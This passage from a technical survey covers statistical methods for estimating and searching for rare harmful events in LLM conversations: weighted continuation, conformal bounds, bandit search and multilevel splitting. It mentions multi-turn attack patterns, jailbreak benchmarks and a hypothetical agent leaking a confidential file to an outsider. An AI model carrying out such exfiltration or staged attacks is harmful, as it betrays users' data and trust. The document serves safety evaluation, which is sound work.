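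Standard results explain why these claims are plausible and are enough to build a similar design, though its details may differ from DAPRO's. Before each round of turns, a predictor reads every unfinished conversation and estimates its *risk* m, the probability of an event if the conversation continues. The evaluator calculates a desired continuation probability for each conversation from its risk and the amount of budget needed to continue it, then adjusts these probabilities to fit the total budget. Each conversation continues at random with its adjusted probability, and the evaluator divides the weight of each one that continues by that probability. At the end, the evaluator uses the weighted events to estimate the event rate or calibrate a predictive bound.

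### The square-root rule

Suppose continuing conversation i costs c_i turns and produces an event with probability m_i. If the evaluator continues it with probability π_i, the variance of the estimated event rate has the same form as that of the miscoverage in the static design:

(1/n²) × the sum of (m_i/π_i − m_i²).

Only the first term depends on the allocation. The evaluator therefore minimises the sum of m_i/π_i while keeping the expected cost, the sum of c_iπ_i, within the budget. With a multiplier λ on the budget, setting the derivative to zero gives

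−m_i/π_i² + λc_i = 0, and therefore π_i = √(m_i/(λc_i)).

A conversation with four times the risk should get twice the probability, and so should one that costs a quarter as much.

In the earlier two-group example, 100 flagged conversations have a risk of 0.2, 900 unflagged ones have a risk of 0.001, and the budget allows 190 second turns. The square roots of the risks are 0.447 and 0.032, which sum to 73.2 over all 1,000 conversations. Scaling them to use the whole budget gives probabilities of 1.16 and 0.082. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the evaluator sets the flagged probability to 1, which uses 100 turns, and divides the other 90 among the 900 unflagged conversations. This gives each unflagged conversation a probability of 0.1, which matches the design in the earlier example.

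Making the probability proportional to the risk itself may seem more natural. With 190 turns it also gives 1 and 0.1 after capping, but with only 50 turns the rules differ a great deal:

| Rule | Flagged | Not flagged | Variance per conversation | Standard error, 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.418 | 2.04 points |
| Proportional to risk | 0.478 | 0.0024 | 0.418 | 2.04 points |
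| Proportional to the square root of risk | 0.306 | 0.0216 | 0.107 | 1.03 points |

The first two rows tie exactly because probabilities proportional to risk give the same precision as equal probabilities when all conversations use the same amount of budget and no probability reaches 1. The unflagged conversations hold only 4% of the expected events, but the proportional rule gives each of them a weight of 418, so they account for 90% of the variance. The square-root rule gives them a weight of 46. Running 50 second turns under this rule gives about the same precision as running 190 with equal probabilities.

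The proportional rule can be correct under a different objective. In *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) divide repeated judge calls among prompt–response pairs to keep the worst error in any pair's score small. Their error bound is roughly the square root of the ratio of the summed score variances to the budget, which matches the error from giving each pair calls in proportion to its variance. For a rare event, the variance is almost equal to the risk, so this split is nearly proportional to risk. Suppose two prompts have event rates of 0.2 and 0.001 and the evaluator can sample 1,000 replies. To estimate the average of the two rates, the evaluator should give the prompts 927 and 73 replies. To minimise the larger of the two errors, the evaluator should give them 994 and 6, because even an estimate of zero for the safer prompt is wrong by only 0.001.

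Minimising the mean weight, as the static design does, makes π depend only on cost, not on risk. In the two-group case with 190 turns, every conversation gets π = 0.19. The mean weight is 5.3, compared with 9.1 under the square-root rule, but the variance of the estimated event rate is almost four times as large. An evaluator who wants to report an event rate should use the predicted risks to set π, provided the predictor is reasonably good.

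The square root also determines how many conversations to start with each of two models. Wang and colleagues consider two treatment arms that lose patients at different rates. If patients in one arm are always half as likely to remain under observation and the arms are otherwise alike, their formula assigns 59% of patients to that arm. Likewise, an evaluator whose budget lets conversations with one model continue half as often should start more conversations with that model.

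### Looking beyond the next turn

A predictor that estimates only the next turn's hazard can mislead the evaluator. Let Π_k be the product of the continuation probabilities up to turn k, so that an event on that turn has weight 1/Π_k. Applying the derivation above to each turn separately makes Π_k proportional to √(h_k/c_k), where h_k is the predicted hazard and c_k the cost of the turn. However, a conversation must pass through the earlier turns to reach turn k, so Π_k can never rise from one turn to the next, even when h_k/c_k does.

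If the hazard and the cost are constant, Π_k should be constant too. The evaluator should then make one draw at the start and run the chosen conversations to the horizon, as in the static design. Stopping a tenth of the remaining conversations before every turn from the second to the twentieth takes as many turns as running 44% of them in full, but the variance is 43% higher.

Deciding turn by turn is useful when the replies change the predicted hazard. If a conversation's hazard drops from 0.04 to 0.01 after turn 5, the evaluator should then continue it with probability 0.5. Continuation should also become less likely when later turns require more tokens. If the budget is set in tokens and turn 20 requires processing twenty times as much text as turn 1, a conversation with a constant hazard should reach turn 20 only 22% as often as turn 1.

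If the hazard is going to rise, the evaluator has to keep the conversation through its quiet early turns. Suppose an attacker spends four turns on harmless preparation, with a hazard of 0.001 per turn, and then attacks for four turns with a hazard of 0.05. Another conversation has a constant hazard of 0.01. At the start, a rule based only on the next turn would give the first conversation about a third of the second's probability of being continued. Over all eight turns, though, the first has a 19% chance of an event and takes 7.7 turns on average, or 0.025 events per turn, so its probability should be 1.6 times the second's. The predictor should estimate the risk and the number of turns over the rest of the run, and the evaluator should use the ratio of risk to turns.

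### Projection onto the budget

Desired probabilities often exceed 1 or require too many turns. A design can correct this by *projection*, which replaces them with the closest set of values that keeps the expected number of turns within the number available and every probability between the floor and 1. "Closest" usually means the smallest sum of squared differences.

If a_i is the desired probability, the solution is

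π_i = a_i − θc_i, raised to the floor or lowered to 1 where necessary,

where θ is the smallest number, zero or above, that brings the expected cost within the budget. Subtracting θc_i takes more from expensive conversations. A computer can find θ by bisection, as in the static design.

Suppose four conversations each take 10 turns to continue, the desired probabilities are 1.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the budget is 20 turns and the floor is 0.05. The four probabilities can then add up to at most 20/10 = 2. Limiting the first to 1 still leaves a sum of 2.2. Subtracting 0.075 from each desired value gives 1.125, 0.625, 0.325 and 0.025. Lowering the first of these to 1 and raising the last to 0.05 makes the sum exactly 2.

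The evaluator could also cap the first probability at 1 and share the remaining 10 turns among the others in the ratio of their desired values. This is what solving the square-root rule again would do:

| Desired probability | Nearest feasible value | Weight | Solved again | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.583 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.325 | 3.1 | 0.333 | 3 |
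| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.083 | 12 |

Projection treats a change from 0.7 to 0.65 and a change from 0.1 to 0.05 as equally large, although the second doubles a weight. If the desired values came from the square-root rule and the predicted risks are right, projection makes the sum of m/π only about 1% higher than solving for the values again. If the last conversation is ten times as risky as predicted, the sum is 19% higher. Solving again is probably better when the aim is a precise estimate of the event rate and the predictor may be wrong, but projection is convenient when the design has several constraints.

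With separate draws, the evaluator in this example could use from 10 to 40 turns, with a standard deviation of about 7. To use exactly 20, the evaluator can always continue the first conversation and choose exactly one of the other three with probabilities 0.625, 0.325 and 0.05, which add up to 1, and the weights stay the same.

The floor applies to the whole run, so it becomes harder to satisfy as a conversation goes on. If a conversation had a 0.2 probability of reaching its current turn and the floor is 0.05, its next continuation probability must be at least 0.25. Once the probability of reaching the current turn is down to 0.05, the evaluator has to run the conversation until the event or the horizon. The budget has to include a reserve for these turns, which is up to 2,500 turns for 1,000 conversations with a 50-turn horizon and the same floor.

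### Calibrating a predictive bound

The evaluator calibrates a lower predictive bound as in the static design, except that each event gets the weight its conversation had on the turn when the event occurred, and that the horizon replaces the cap M.

Suppose 1,000 conversations started and the target coverage is 90%, so miscoverage can be at most 10%. At some level τ, 30 events with weight 1, 14 with weight 2.5 and 4 with weight 10 came before the predicted quantile. The weighted total is 30 + 35 + 40 = 105, so the estimated miscoverage is 10.5% and the level fails. If one of the four events with weight 10 no longer counts at a slightly lower level, the estimate drops to 9.5% and that level passes because of a single conversation. The standard error at the first level is about 2.3 points, and the four events with weight 10 account for more than three-quarters of the variance.

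*Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) similarly weights each patient whose outcome is known to lie inside the prediction set by one over the estimated probability of having followed that patient long enough to know. An evaluator is better off weighting the misses, as in the example. Both estimates are right on average, but if every conversation has a one-in-ten chance of a full run and the true coverage is 90%, the variance per conversation is 8.19 when the evaluator weights the correct bounds and 0.99 when they weight the misses.

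Counting misses also makes it possible to base a guarantee on the mean weight. Bounds become too long only when the evaluator underestimates the miscoverage. Each conversation contributes either zero or a positive weight, so a few very large weights can push the estimate far too high but cannot push it far too low. For independent contributions X that are never negative, a standard inequality says that the average falls short of its expected value by more than t with probability at most

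exp(−nt²/(2 × the mean of X²)).

A conversation that would have a weight of w contributes w with probability 1/w if the event comes too early, and zero otherwise. The mean of X² is therefore at most the mean weight w̄. Setting the probability to δ gives a coverage shortfall of at most

√(2w̄ × ln(1/δ)/n).

Searching over many levels does not increase this shortfall, because coverage can fall further short only if the evaluator accepts the particular level at which the true miscoverage exceeds the target by exactly this amount.

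Suppose 95% of 20,000 calibration conversations have a weight of 3 and the other 5% have a weight of 23, so the mean weight is 4. With δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 3.5 points, so a design with a 90% target guarantees at least 86.5%. The theorem for the static design would use the largest weight, 23, and guarantee only 50%. With 1,000 calibration conversations, the bound on the shortfall rises from 3.5 to 15.5 points, so a tight guarantee still requires a large calibration set.

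This argument gives a bound of the form Feldman and Romano claim, but it assumes the conversations are independent. Projecting the probabilities onto a shared budget makes each one depend on the other conversations, so a proof needs further steps. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing λ on separate pilot conversations and keeping it fixed. Each probability then depends only on its own conversation's text, but total usage matches the budget only on average.

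Maor Lotan and colleagues prove a related guarantee for agent tasks that allows for dependence on earlier tasks. They do not know the variance of their weighted errors, so they use the largest possible weight in its place. The resulting term in their theorem grows with the square root of that weight and would be 8.3 points in the example with 20,000 conversations. They divide the budget by adapting the static design, with one draw per task and conditionally independent censoring, even though their paper appeared after DAPRO and has Feldman and Romano as co-authors.

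### What a poor predictor costs

The evaluator can limit the extra variance from a poor predictor by dividing half the budget equally and the other half by the square-root rule. In the two-group case with 190 turns, this gives flagged conversations a probability of 0.68 and the others 0.14. The table shows the variance per conversation when the flag works as expected, when both groups have the same event rate, and when every event comes from an unflagged conversation. The overall event rate is 2.09% in all three.

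| True situation | Equal probabilities | Half and half | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag works | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| The flag is uninformative | 0.110 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| All events are unflagged | 0.110 | 0.153 | 0.209 |

The mixed design keeps most of the benefit when the flag works. No matter how bad the predictor is, each weight is at most twice what it would be under equal probabilities, so the sum of m/π can at most double. This makes the mixed design a sensible default when the evaluator has not tested the predictor on similar conversations.

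Errors in the predicted risks also matter less under the square-root rule than under the proportional rule. Suppose all conversations have the same true risk, but the predictor overestimates it by a factor of four for half of them and underestimates it by a factor of four for the rest. If no probability is at its cap, the sum of m/π is 1.56 times as high as with equal probabilities under the square-root rule, and 4.5 times as high under the proportional rule.

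Predictions also cost money. In the two-group case, the evaluator needs 1,000 predictions to decide how to use 190 turns. Without the flag, the evaluator would need about 720 second turns for the same precision. The predictor therefore saves money only if each prediction costs less than about 0.53 times as much as a turn. A small classifier will usually be cheap enough, but a large model that rereads the whole conversation may not be.

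### Updating the bound during a conversation

The replies can also improve the prediction. Suppose 10% of prompts have a hazard of 0.05 per turn and the rest have a hazard of 0.001. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind a prompt is can predict at the start, with 90% coverage, that the conversation will reach turn 28 without an event. After 20 turns without an event, only 3.9% of the remaining conversations have prompts with the higher hazard, and the evaluator can predict another 67 turns without an event at the same coverage. The text of the replies may improve the prediction further.

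*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* calibrates predictions of this kind for patients. The method fits a model that predicts T from each patient's history up to a chosen decision time. It forms intervals between a low and a high predicted quantile and widens them until their weighted coverage, among patients who reach the decision time without the event, meets the target. The paper shows that predictions made at the start can be of little use. In two simulated data sets from earlier work, 90% lower bounds were close to zero even when computed from the true quantiles given the starting information. The history-aware method cut the median interval length by up to 75% in the paper's simulations, and by 9% to 60% for predictions made at year 5 in two public medical data sets.

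The method allows censoring to depend on the history so far, as it does in a turn-by-turn design, but its guarantee is very sensitive to errors in the estimated censoring probabilities. The guaranteed coverage falls by the typical error divided by sη², where s is the share of patients who reach the decision time without an event and η is the probability floor. With s = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a typical error of one percentage point lowers the guaranteed coverage by 111 points, so no guarantee remains. The paper offers two extensions that depend less on these estimates. An evaluator who has recorded the true probabilities avoids this error.

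A second term in the guarantee covers chance variation in the calibration set and grows in proportion to the largest weight, 1/η. With 20,000 calibration cases and a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration set, this term is at least 9.6 points for the same s and η. A guarantee based on the mean weight would probably make this term smaller too.

The method is also harder to apply when events are rare, because it uses only cases in which the event has occurred and requires every event, however late, to have at least a probability η of being seen. A design that stops all conversations at turn 200 cannot meet this condition, because an event at turn 5,000 would never be observed. The evaluator can instead predict the smaller of T and 200, and count a conversation that reaches turn 200 as fully observed, but the prediction then doesn't cover later turns.

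*Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (2026) also makes predictions for cases that have reached a given time without the event. It divides by the sum of the weights rather than the number of cases, and it estimates the censoring probabilities with a Kaplan–Meier curve that depends only on time. An evaluator who chose which conversations to continue based on their replies should use the recorded probabilities instead of that curve.

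## Searching for events with bandit rules and splitting

An evaluator who only wants to find failures does not need to keep the weights small, so they can use every turn where an event seems most likely. The turn-by-turn designs relied on a predictor of each conversation's risk. An evaluator without a predictor has to learn where events are likely from the search itself, which is difficult because risky and safe prompts produce the same results until the first events occur.

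### What the search should count

Such a search is a *bandit problem*, like a gambler's choice among slot machines. Each slot machine, or *arm*, is usually a prompt, but it can also be an attack method or a whole language model. Each play is one turn. The best rule for choosing arms depends on what the evaluator wants to count.

To collect as many events as possible, the evaluator should keep returning to any prompt that has produced several, though this may yield hundreds of examples of the same failure. If each prompt counts only once, as in the thousand-prompt example, the evaluator should leave a prompt after its first event. To find the single riskiest prompt, the evaluator should use most turns to compare the leading candidates.

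An evaluator may also want to list every prompt whose event probability exceeds some threshold, such as 1%. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) compares this to an exam, where everyone above the pass mark passes, and compares picking a fixed number of top arms to a contest. When the goal is to list every prompt above the threshold, turns are most useful on prompts close to it. Developers who plan to fix the failures may care most about how many distinct failures the search finds, which calls for a different rule.

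### Why the usual rules start blind

An evaluator needs about 1,050 replies per prompt to distinguish a prompt with an event probability of 0.01 from one with 0.001, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. With 20 replies per prompt, the first prompt produces no events 82% of the time and the second produces none 98% of the time.

The *upper confidence bound* rule plays the arm with the highest sum of its average so far and a bonus for uncertainty. In the standard version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number spent on that arm. After 20 turns on each of 1,000 prompts, the bonus is 0.995, about 50 times the hazard of a risky prompt. A prompt with one event has an average of 0.05, so the rule gives it only two extra turns before going back to the others. The search therefore splits the budget almost evenly across prompts.

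*Thompson sampling* draws a plausible probability for each prompt, given its results so far, and gives the next turn to the prompt with the highest draw. If the evaluator initially treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a prompt with one event in 20 turns is nearly nine times as likely to get the next turn as any single prompt without one. Among a thousand prompts, it would still get less than 1% of the turns. An event counts for much more if the evaluator initially believes that most probabilities are small. With a starting distribution of Beta(0.1, 10), the expected probability after 20 turns is 0.003 without an event and 0.037 with one.

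Even a well-chosen starting belief does not help if each prompt counts only once. Every event-free turn is slight evidence that a prompt is safe, so a prompt with 30 of them is less likely to produce an event on its next turn than one with 20. If nothing else distinguishes the prompts, the next turn should always go to the prompt that has had the fewest. This rule splits the budget evenly, except that it can reassign the turns saved when conversations stop at their first event.

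Those savings are large only when events are common. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts whose success probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. An even split of 50 samples succeeds on 1.72 prompts on average. Giving each prompt ten samples first, then the remaining 30 to whichever has not succeeded, raises the average to 1.87. By contrast, in the thousand-prompt example, stopping at the first event frees only about 36 of the 20,000 turns.

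The problem remains even with methods designed for rare events. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) simplifies an existing rule by treating the event counts as Poisson-distributed, which is accurate when probabilities are small. The simplified rule runs 6 to 12 times faster but needs 1 to 13% more samples.

Bandit rules can save many replies when outcomes vary from prompt to prompt and are not too rare. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many prompts have a pass rate above a chosen threshold. Its greedy rule picks the prompt whose next reply should most reduce the uncertainty about that number. The rule needed 43–44% fewer replies than an even split on two benchmarks of agent tasks, and over 50% fewer on a comparison of two chat models. It saved few replies on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench,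 because the tested model treated nearly all of them the same way.

Kher and colleagues note that their uncertainty estimates remain valid when the results guide the allocation. This is true if the starting belief is right, but with rare events that belief can determine the answer. Suppose the evaluator starts by treating every event probability as equally likely, and a prompt then shows no event in 20 turns. The evaluator would calculate an 81% chance that the prompt's event probability exceeds 1%. For the thousand prompts, the evaluator would report that about 810 are above the threshold, when only ten are. Reducing the 81% to 5% takes almost 300 event-free turns per prompt.

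### Sequential halving on 64 prompts

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced *sequential halving*, a simple rule for finding the best arm with a fixed budget. It gives every round the same number of turns, divides them equally among the remaining arms, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. With 64 prompts and 3,840 turns, there are six rounds of 640 turns:

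| Round | Prompts left | Turns for each | Chance that a prompt with hazard 0.01 shows no event in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4 | 160 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 320 | 0.04 |

Suppose one prompt has a hazard of 0.01 and the other 63 never produce the event. In the first round, the risky prompt produces no event with probability 0.90. All 64 prompts then have the same record, so the evaluator must break the tie at random. The risky prompt's chance of surviving the round is therefore 0.10 + 0.90/2, or 0.55. Over all six rounds, the search finds an event only 29% of the time, compared with 45% for an even split of 60 turns per prompt. The risky prompt would almost certainly produce an event in the later rounds, but it has usually been eliminated before then.

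The same rule works much better where successes are frequent. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) uses sequential halving to search large collections of models for the most accurate one, starting with 5 to 25 questions per model. In one collection, its choice ranked 69th on average, compared with 234th for a random choice. Typical accuracies there are above 50%, so even a few questions separate good models from bad ones. According to the paper, rankings become noisy if some models get easier questions than others, which is a reason to give every model the same questions.

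### Getting information from something other than events

A graded judge score can separate risky prompts from the rest before any event occurs. Suppose the judge scores each reply from 0 to 100, and the risky prompt's replies score half a standard deviation higher on average than those of the other 63. After ten turns each, the risky prompt ranks in the top half about 94% of the time, compared with 55% when the judge only answers yes or no.

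The evaluator can also guarantee every prompt a minimum share of the turns. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one event in the 64-prompt example. In the last row, the evaluator splits half of the budget evenly across the prompts and uses the other half for sequential halving.

| Use of 3,840 turns | Yes-or-no verdicts | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60 turns for every prompt | 45% | 45% |
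| Sequential halving | 29% | about 94% |
| 30 turns for every prompt, then halving | 40% | about 96% |

The minimum share recovers most of the loss when verdicts are yes or no. With graded scores, it causes no loss in this example, because the first cut then uses 35 turns per prompt instead of ten. But the scores have to track the risk of the event. A score that only measures how sensitive the topic is might be no better than random, and the chance for sequential halving would then return to 29%.

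Raman and colleagues' full method uses graded scores. After a few samples per prompt, it estimates each prompt's score distribution and allocates the remaining samples to the prompts where the expected best score would rise most. They used it to find the most helpful replies, and it was competitive with an even split that had a 20% larger budget. An evaluator could use a harm score instead, although estimating the extreme end of a distribution from a few mild replies is probably harder.

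Results from similar prompts can also help predict which prompts will fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They then trained a classifier on the results to rank the prompts that had not failed. Running these prompts 150 times each revealed failures in 790 of 4,923 for Qwen and 214 of 5,610 for Gemma. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the newly failing prompts for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, while a random tenth would be expected to contain 10%. A much simpler ranking, by average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed, did almost as well, at 24.0% and 16.8%.

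The ranking is informative, but comparing it with a random tenth overstates its usefulness. Running each prompt in the top tenth 150 times took about 74,000 turns on Qwen and found 201 failing prompts. A Beta distribution fitted to the reported Qwen figures suggests that splitting those turns evenly, with 15 for each of the 4,923 prompts, would have found about 300. Stopping deep runs at their first failure would narrow the gap but probably not close it. Many of the hidden failures occur in several per cent of replies, so most of the 150 turns go to prompts that have already failed or probably never will. An evaluator should use such a ranking to shift turns towards the suspicious prompts without taking nearly all of them from the rest.

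Results from other models can also guide testing. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested reinforcement-learning agents using a failure predictor trained on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from patterns in other models' answers, then uses a bandit rule to choose which model to test on which questions, aiming to find the most accurate model with fewer calls. If a new model fails on different prompts than earlier models did, these predictions could steer a search away from its failures.

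### Allocating judge calls by variance

The rule that Saha and colleagues use to divide repeated judge calls is also a bandit rule. If the score variances were known, each call would go to the prompt–response pair with the highest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of its scores and n is the number of calls it has had. Since they are unknown, the method first gives every pair the same number of calls and then replaces σ² with an upper limit on the estimated variance. For K pairs, a budget of B calls and normally distributed scores, the largest error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of the order of

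√((sum of the σ²) / B × ln(4KB/δ)).

In tests on 1,000 pairs, about 50,000 calls under this rule gave roughly the same largest error as 100,000 calls divided evenly. When GPT-4.1 nano rated helpfulness, the errors were 0.265 under the rule and 0.291 with even division. The theorem does not cover these results because it requires 16 ln(4KB/δ) initial calls per pair, or about 385 for a budget of 50,000, and the experiments used about 20. Saha and colleagues tuned δ to work well across their experiments, and a different value removed nearly all of the gain.

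The rule can fail badly for rare events because its upper limit is the estimated variance multiplied by a factor. A prompt with no events has an estimated variance of zero, so its upper limit is also zero. With a hazard of 0.01, a prompt has an 82% chance of producing no events in its 20 initial turns. It then gets no further turns as long as any other prompt has had an event. The problem does not arise in the theory because normally distributed scores never give an estimated variance of exactly zero. The evaluator can avoid it by adding one imaginary event and one imaginary safe reply to each record. After 20 event-free turns, the estimated probability is then 1/22 and the variance is 0.043.

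Saha and colleagues also keep each reply fixed and repeat only the judging, so their results offer little guidance on how to divide new replies among conversations. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the approach to several judges with different costs, since a small specialised judge may be more reliable in its own field than an expensive general model. It deliberately overestimates the variances to make the allocation more stable.

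### Finding as many distinct failures as possible

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies searches in which a repeat find has no value. Its application is power grids, where operators have minutes to find as many dangerous faults as possible among more than 100,000 candidates. Several samplers propose faults at random, and the searcher chooses which sampler to use next. In a language-model evaluation, the samplers could be attack methods or sources of prompts.

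Their rule, Good-UCB, needs an estimate of how likely each generator is to produce a failure that nobody has seen yet. It uses an estimator developed by Good and Turing during their wartime codebreaking:

probability of a new failure ≈ (number of failures seen exactly once) / n,

where n is the number of turns spent on that generator. A failure with probability P per turn is still unseen after n turns with probability (1 − P)^n, so it adds P(1 − P)^n to the expected chance of a new failure. It adds P(1 − P)^(n−1) to the expected value of the estimate, which is almost the same. If the generators can produce the same failures, the rule counts only failures seen once across all of them.

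Suppose attacker A has caused 12 events in 200 turns, each a different kind of failure, and attacker B has caused 30 events in 200 turns, but with only three kinds of failure, each repeated many times. The estimates are 12/200, or 0.06, for A and zero for B. A rule that counts events would choose B. The evaluator also has to decide when two failures are the same kind, and a finer classification raises the estimates.

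Good-UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, C√(ln(4t)/n), so its early choices also depend little on the estimates. In the example, C = 1/2 gives each attacker a bonus of 0.096, which is more than A's estimate, and the value of C used in the theory gives a bonus of 0.80. Bubeck and colleagues used C = 1/2 in simulations where up to half of a generator's output was of interest. For rarer items they tried 0.1 and 0.02, and they recommend a smaller C when little remains to be found.

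The guarantees are also weak for rare events. With three attackers and 20,000 turns, the paper's first bound guarantees only that the rule finds at most about 18,000 fewer failures than the best strategy. The main result bounds the number of turns the rule needs to bring every attacker's chance of a new failure below a chosen level. For a level of 1%, this bound is over 20 million turns more than the best strategy needs. A more useful result applies in the limit of a very large number of items. In one simulation with seven generators, 51.2% of the first generator's items were interesting, and this share halved with each subsequent generator, down to 0.8%. The formulas imply that Good-UCB needs 57% as many turns as an even split here to reduce the unseen share to 0.4% for every generator. Good-UCB saves no turns if all the generators are equally good.

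### Copying conversations that get part of the way

Some events require several steps. An agent might leak a confidential file by opening it, drafting a message that includes it, and sending the message to an outsider. *Multilevel splitting* treats each step as a stage. The evaluator runs many conversations until some reach the first stage, copies those, and continues the copies until some reach the next stage. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses splitting for a different purpose, traces the method to Kahn and Harris in 1951.

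The event probability is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the conversation has passed the earlier ones. Suppose 33 of 333 conversations reach the first stage. The evaluator makes 333 copies of those 33, and 30 copies reach the second stage. Of another 333 copies made from those 30, 40 end in the event. The estimated probability is

33/333 × 30/333 × 40/333 ≈ 0.0011.

If each stage has a true probability of 0.1, its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 × 333), or 0.027. The three stages add up to 0.081, a relative standard error of about 0.28. With 1,000 plain runs at the same event probability of 0.001, the relative standard error is 1.0, and reaching 0.28 would take about 12,300 plain runs.

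This calculation assumes that all conversations that reach a stage have the same chance of reaching the next. Suppose instead that a tenth of those that reach the first stage will always reach the second and the others never will. The overall probability is the same, but only about three of the 33 conversations can reach the second stage, and copying the other 30 does not help. The relative standard error rises to nearly 0.6. In a severe case, the event comes only from conversations that looked unpromising at the first stage, and most searches find nothing.

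The stage score should therefore group conversations by their chance of eventually producing the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal score is as hard to obtain as the answer, because its value before the first word is the rare probability being estimated. A predictor of this score is also hard to train, because ordinary runs contain very few events. A yes-or-no judge provides no intermediate stages.

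The evaluator must also be able to save a conversation and continue it several times with fresh randomness. With a chat model, resending the transcript is usually enough. With an agent, the evaluator has to restore files, accounts and anything else the agent has changed, which may be impossible if the agent has used outside services.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) branches simulated customer conversations from intermediate points to find more failures. On airline tasks, one run per task with two branches found failures in 40 tasks using 473,000 tokens, while five full runs per task without branching found failures in the same number of tasks using 903,000. Part of the reduction comes from not repeating the opening turns. These figures count failing tasks, so they show that branching helps a search but do not give a failure rate.

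### Splitting within a single reply

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to partly written replies. The method pauses all replies at fixed points, sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to end in the event, and gives every group the same number of copies. Each group keeps its total weight. If 95 of 100 replies look harmless and five look suspicious, the method might continue 50 copies from each group. Each harmless-looking copy then has a weight of 0.95/50 = 0.019, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001. If ten suspicious copies and no others end in the event, its estimated probability is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

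The estimate is right on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping increases its variance. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of about 0.000012 of continuing a given opening with toxic text. Liu and colleagues spent 14,336 samples on each estimate and compared several groupings with plain sampling:

| How the method grouped partial replies | Efficiency relative to plain sampling | Share of estimates that were zero |
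|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91.2% |
| By toxicity score so far | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity score (three versions) | 1.01 to 2.16 | 2.9% to 8.8% |

Plain sampling would return zero about 84% of the time with this budget, so a good grouping finds events far more reliably. The gain in precision is modest, because a few estimates are far too high. Grouping by the toxicity score alone is less than half as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because a story's first words poorly predict how toxic it will become. The better groupings use *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, so an evaluator needs access to the model's internals to use them.

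Liu and colleagues also report that the average estimate differed from a reference value by as little as 1.0%. These errors are weak evidence of accuracy, because the reference value comes from about 13 events in a million samples and is itself uncertain by about 28%.

On requests for harmful content to Llama 3.1 8B, the method used 1,024 samples per estimate. For illegal goods, where the event rate was 0.25%, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.16 expected from plain sampling. For disinformation and for hate and harassment, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the estimates varied at least as much as plain sampling would. These comparisons are rough, with only five runs per category, but they suggest that splitting is worthwhile only when the event is rare. The method's samples can also be reused if the definition of the event changes later. Liu and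 colleagues reused samples from a search for very toxic stories to estimate the rate under a looser definition, with errors of 1% to 14%. Two methods that change the model's sampling towards the original event had errors of about 60%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a small model's activations to estimate how often random inputs make the model produce a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Searches over input text often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. Splitting avoided many of these zeros by setting each new level from the scores reached so far and slightly altering the surviving activations. However, it samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy depends on the fit. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting did better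 than the strongest alternative on two of three small models and about as well on the third. The alternative tended to overestimate and could do better when underestimates were penalized more.

### Searching first, then estimating

A search that finds an event shows that the event can occur, provided the judge is right. It does not show how common the event is, because the evaluator chose turns that seemed likely to produce it. Searches that record probabilities are exceptions, and splitting does this through its weights. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) searches over possible replies one token at a time and records each reply's probability. Adding up the probabilities of the different harmful replies gives a lower bound on the chance of harm. For example, three harmful replies with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million show that the chance is at least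 3.5 in a million, but give no upper limit.

An evaluator without such records can use part of the budget to search and the rest to estimate the rate from fresh replies. Suppose the search takes 10,000 of the 20,000 turns in the thousand-prompt example and picks out 100 suspicious prompts, including eight of the ten risky ones. The evaluator fixes this list and sets the search results aside. Half of the remaining turns go to the suspicious prompts and half to the other 900, and each turn uses a prompt drawn at random from its group. The estimated event rate per reply is

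0.1 × (events in the suspicious group / 5,000) + 0.9 × (events in the other group / 5,000).

On average, this gives the true rate of 2.1 per 10,000, with a standard error of 1.1. Splitting all 20,000 turns evenly, with no search, would give a standard error of 1.0. The search therefore loses almost no precision, and it finds failures that developers can study. If the list is no better than a random one, the standard error rises to 1.9.

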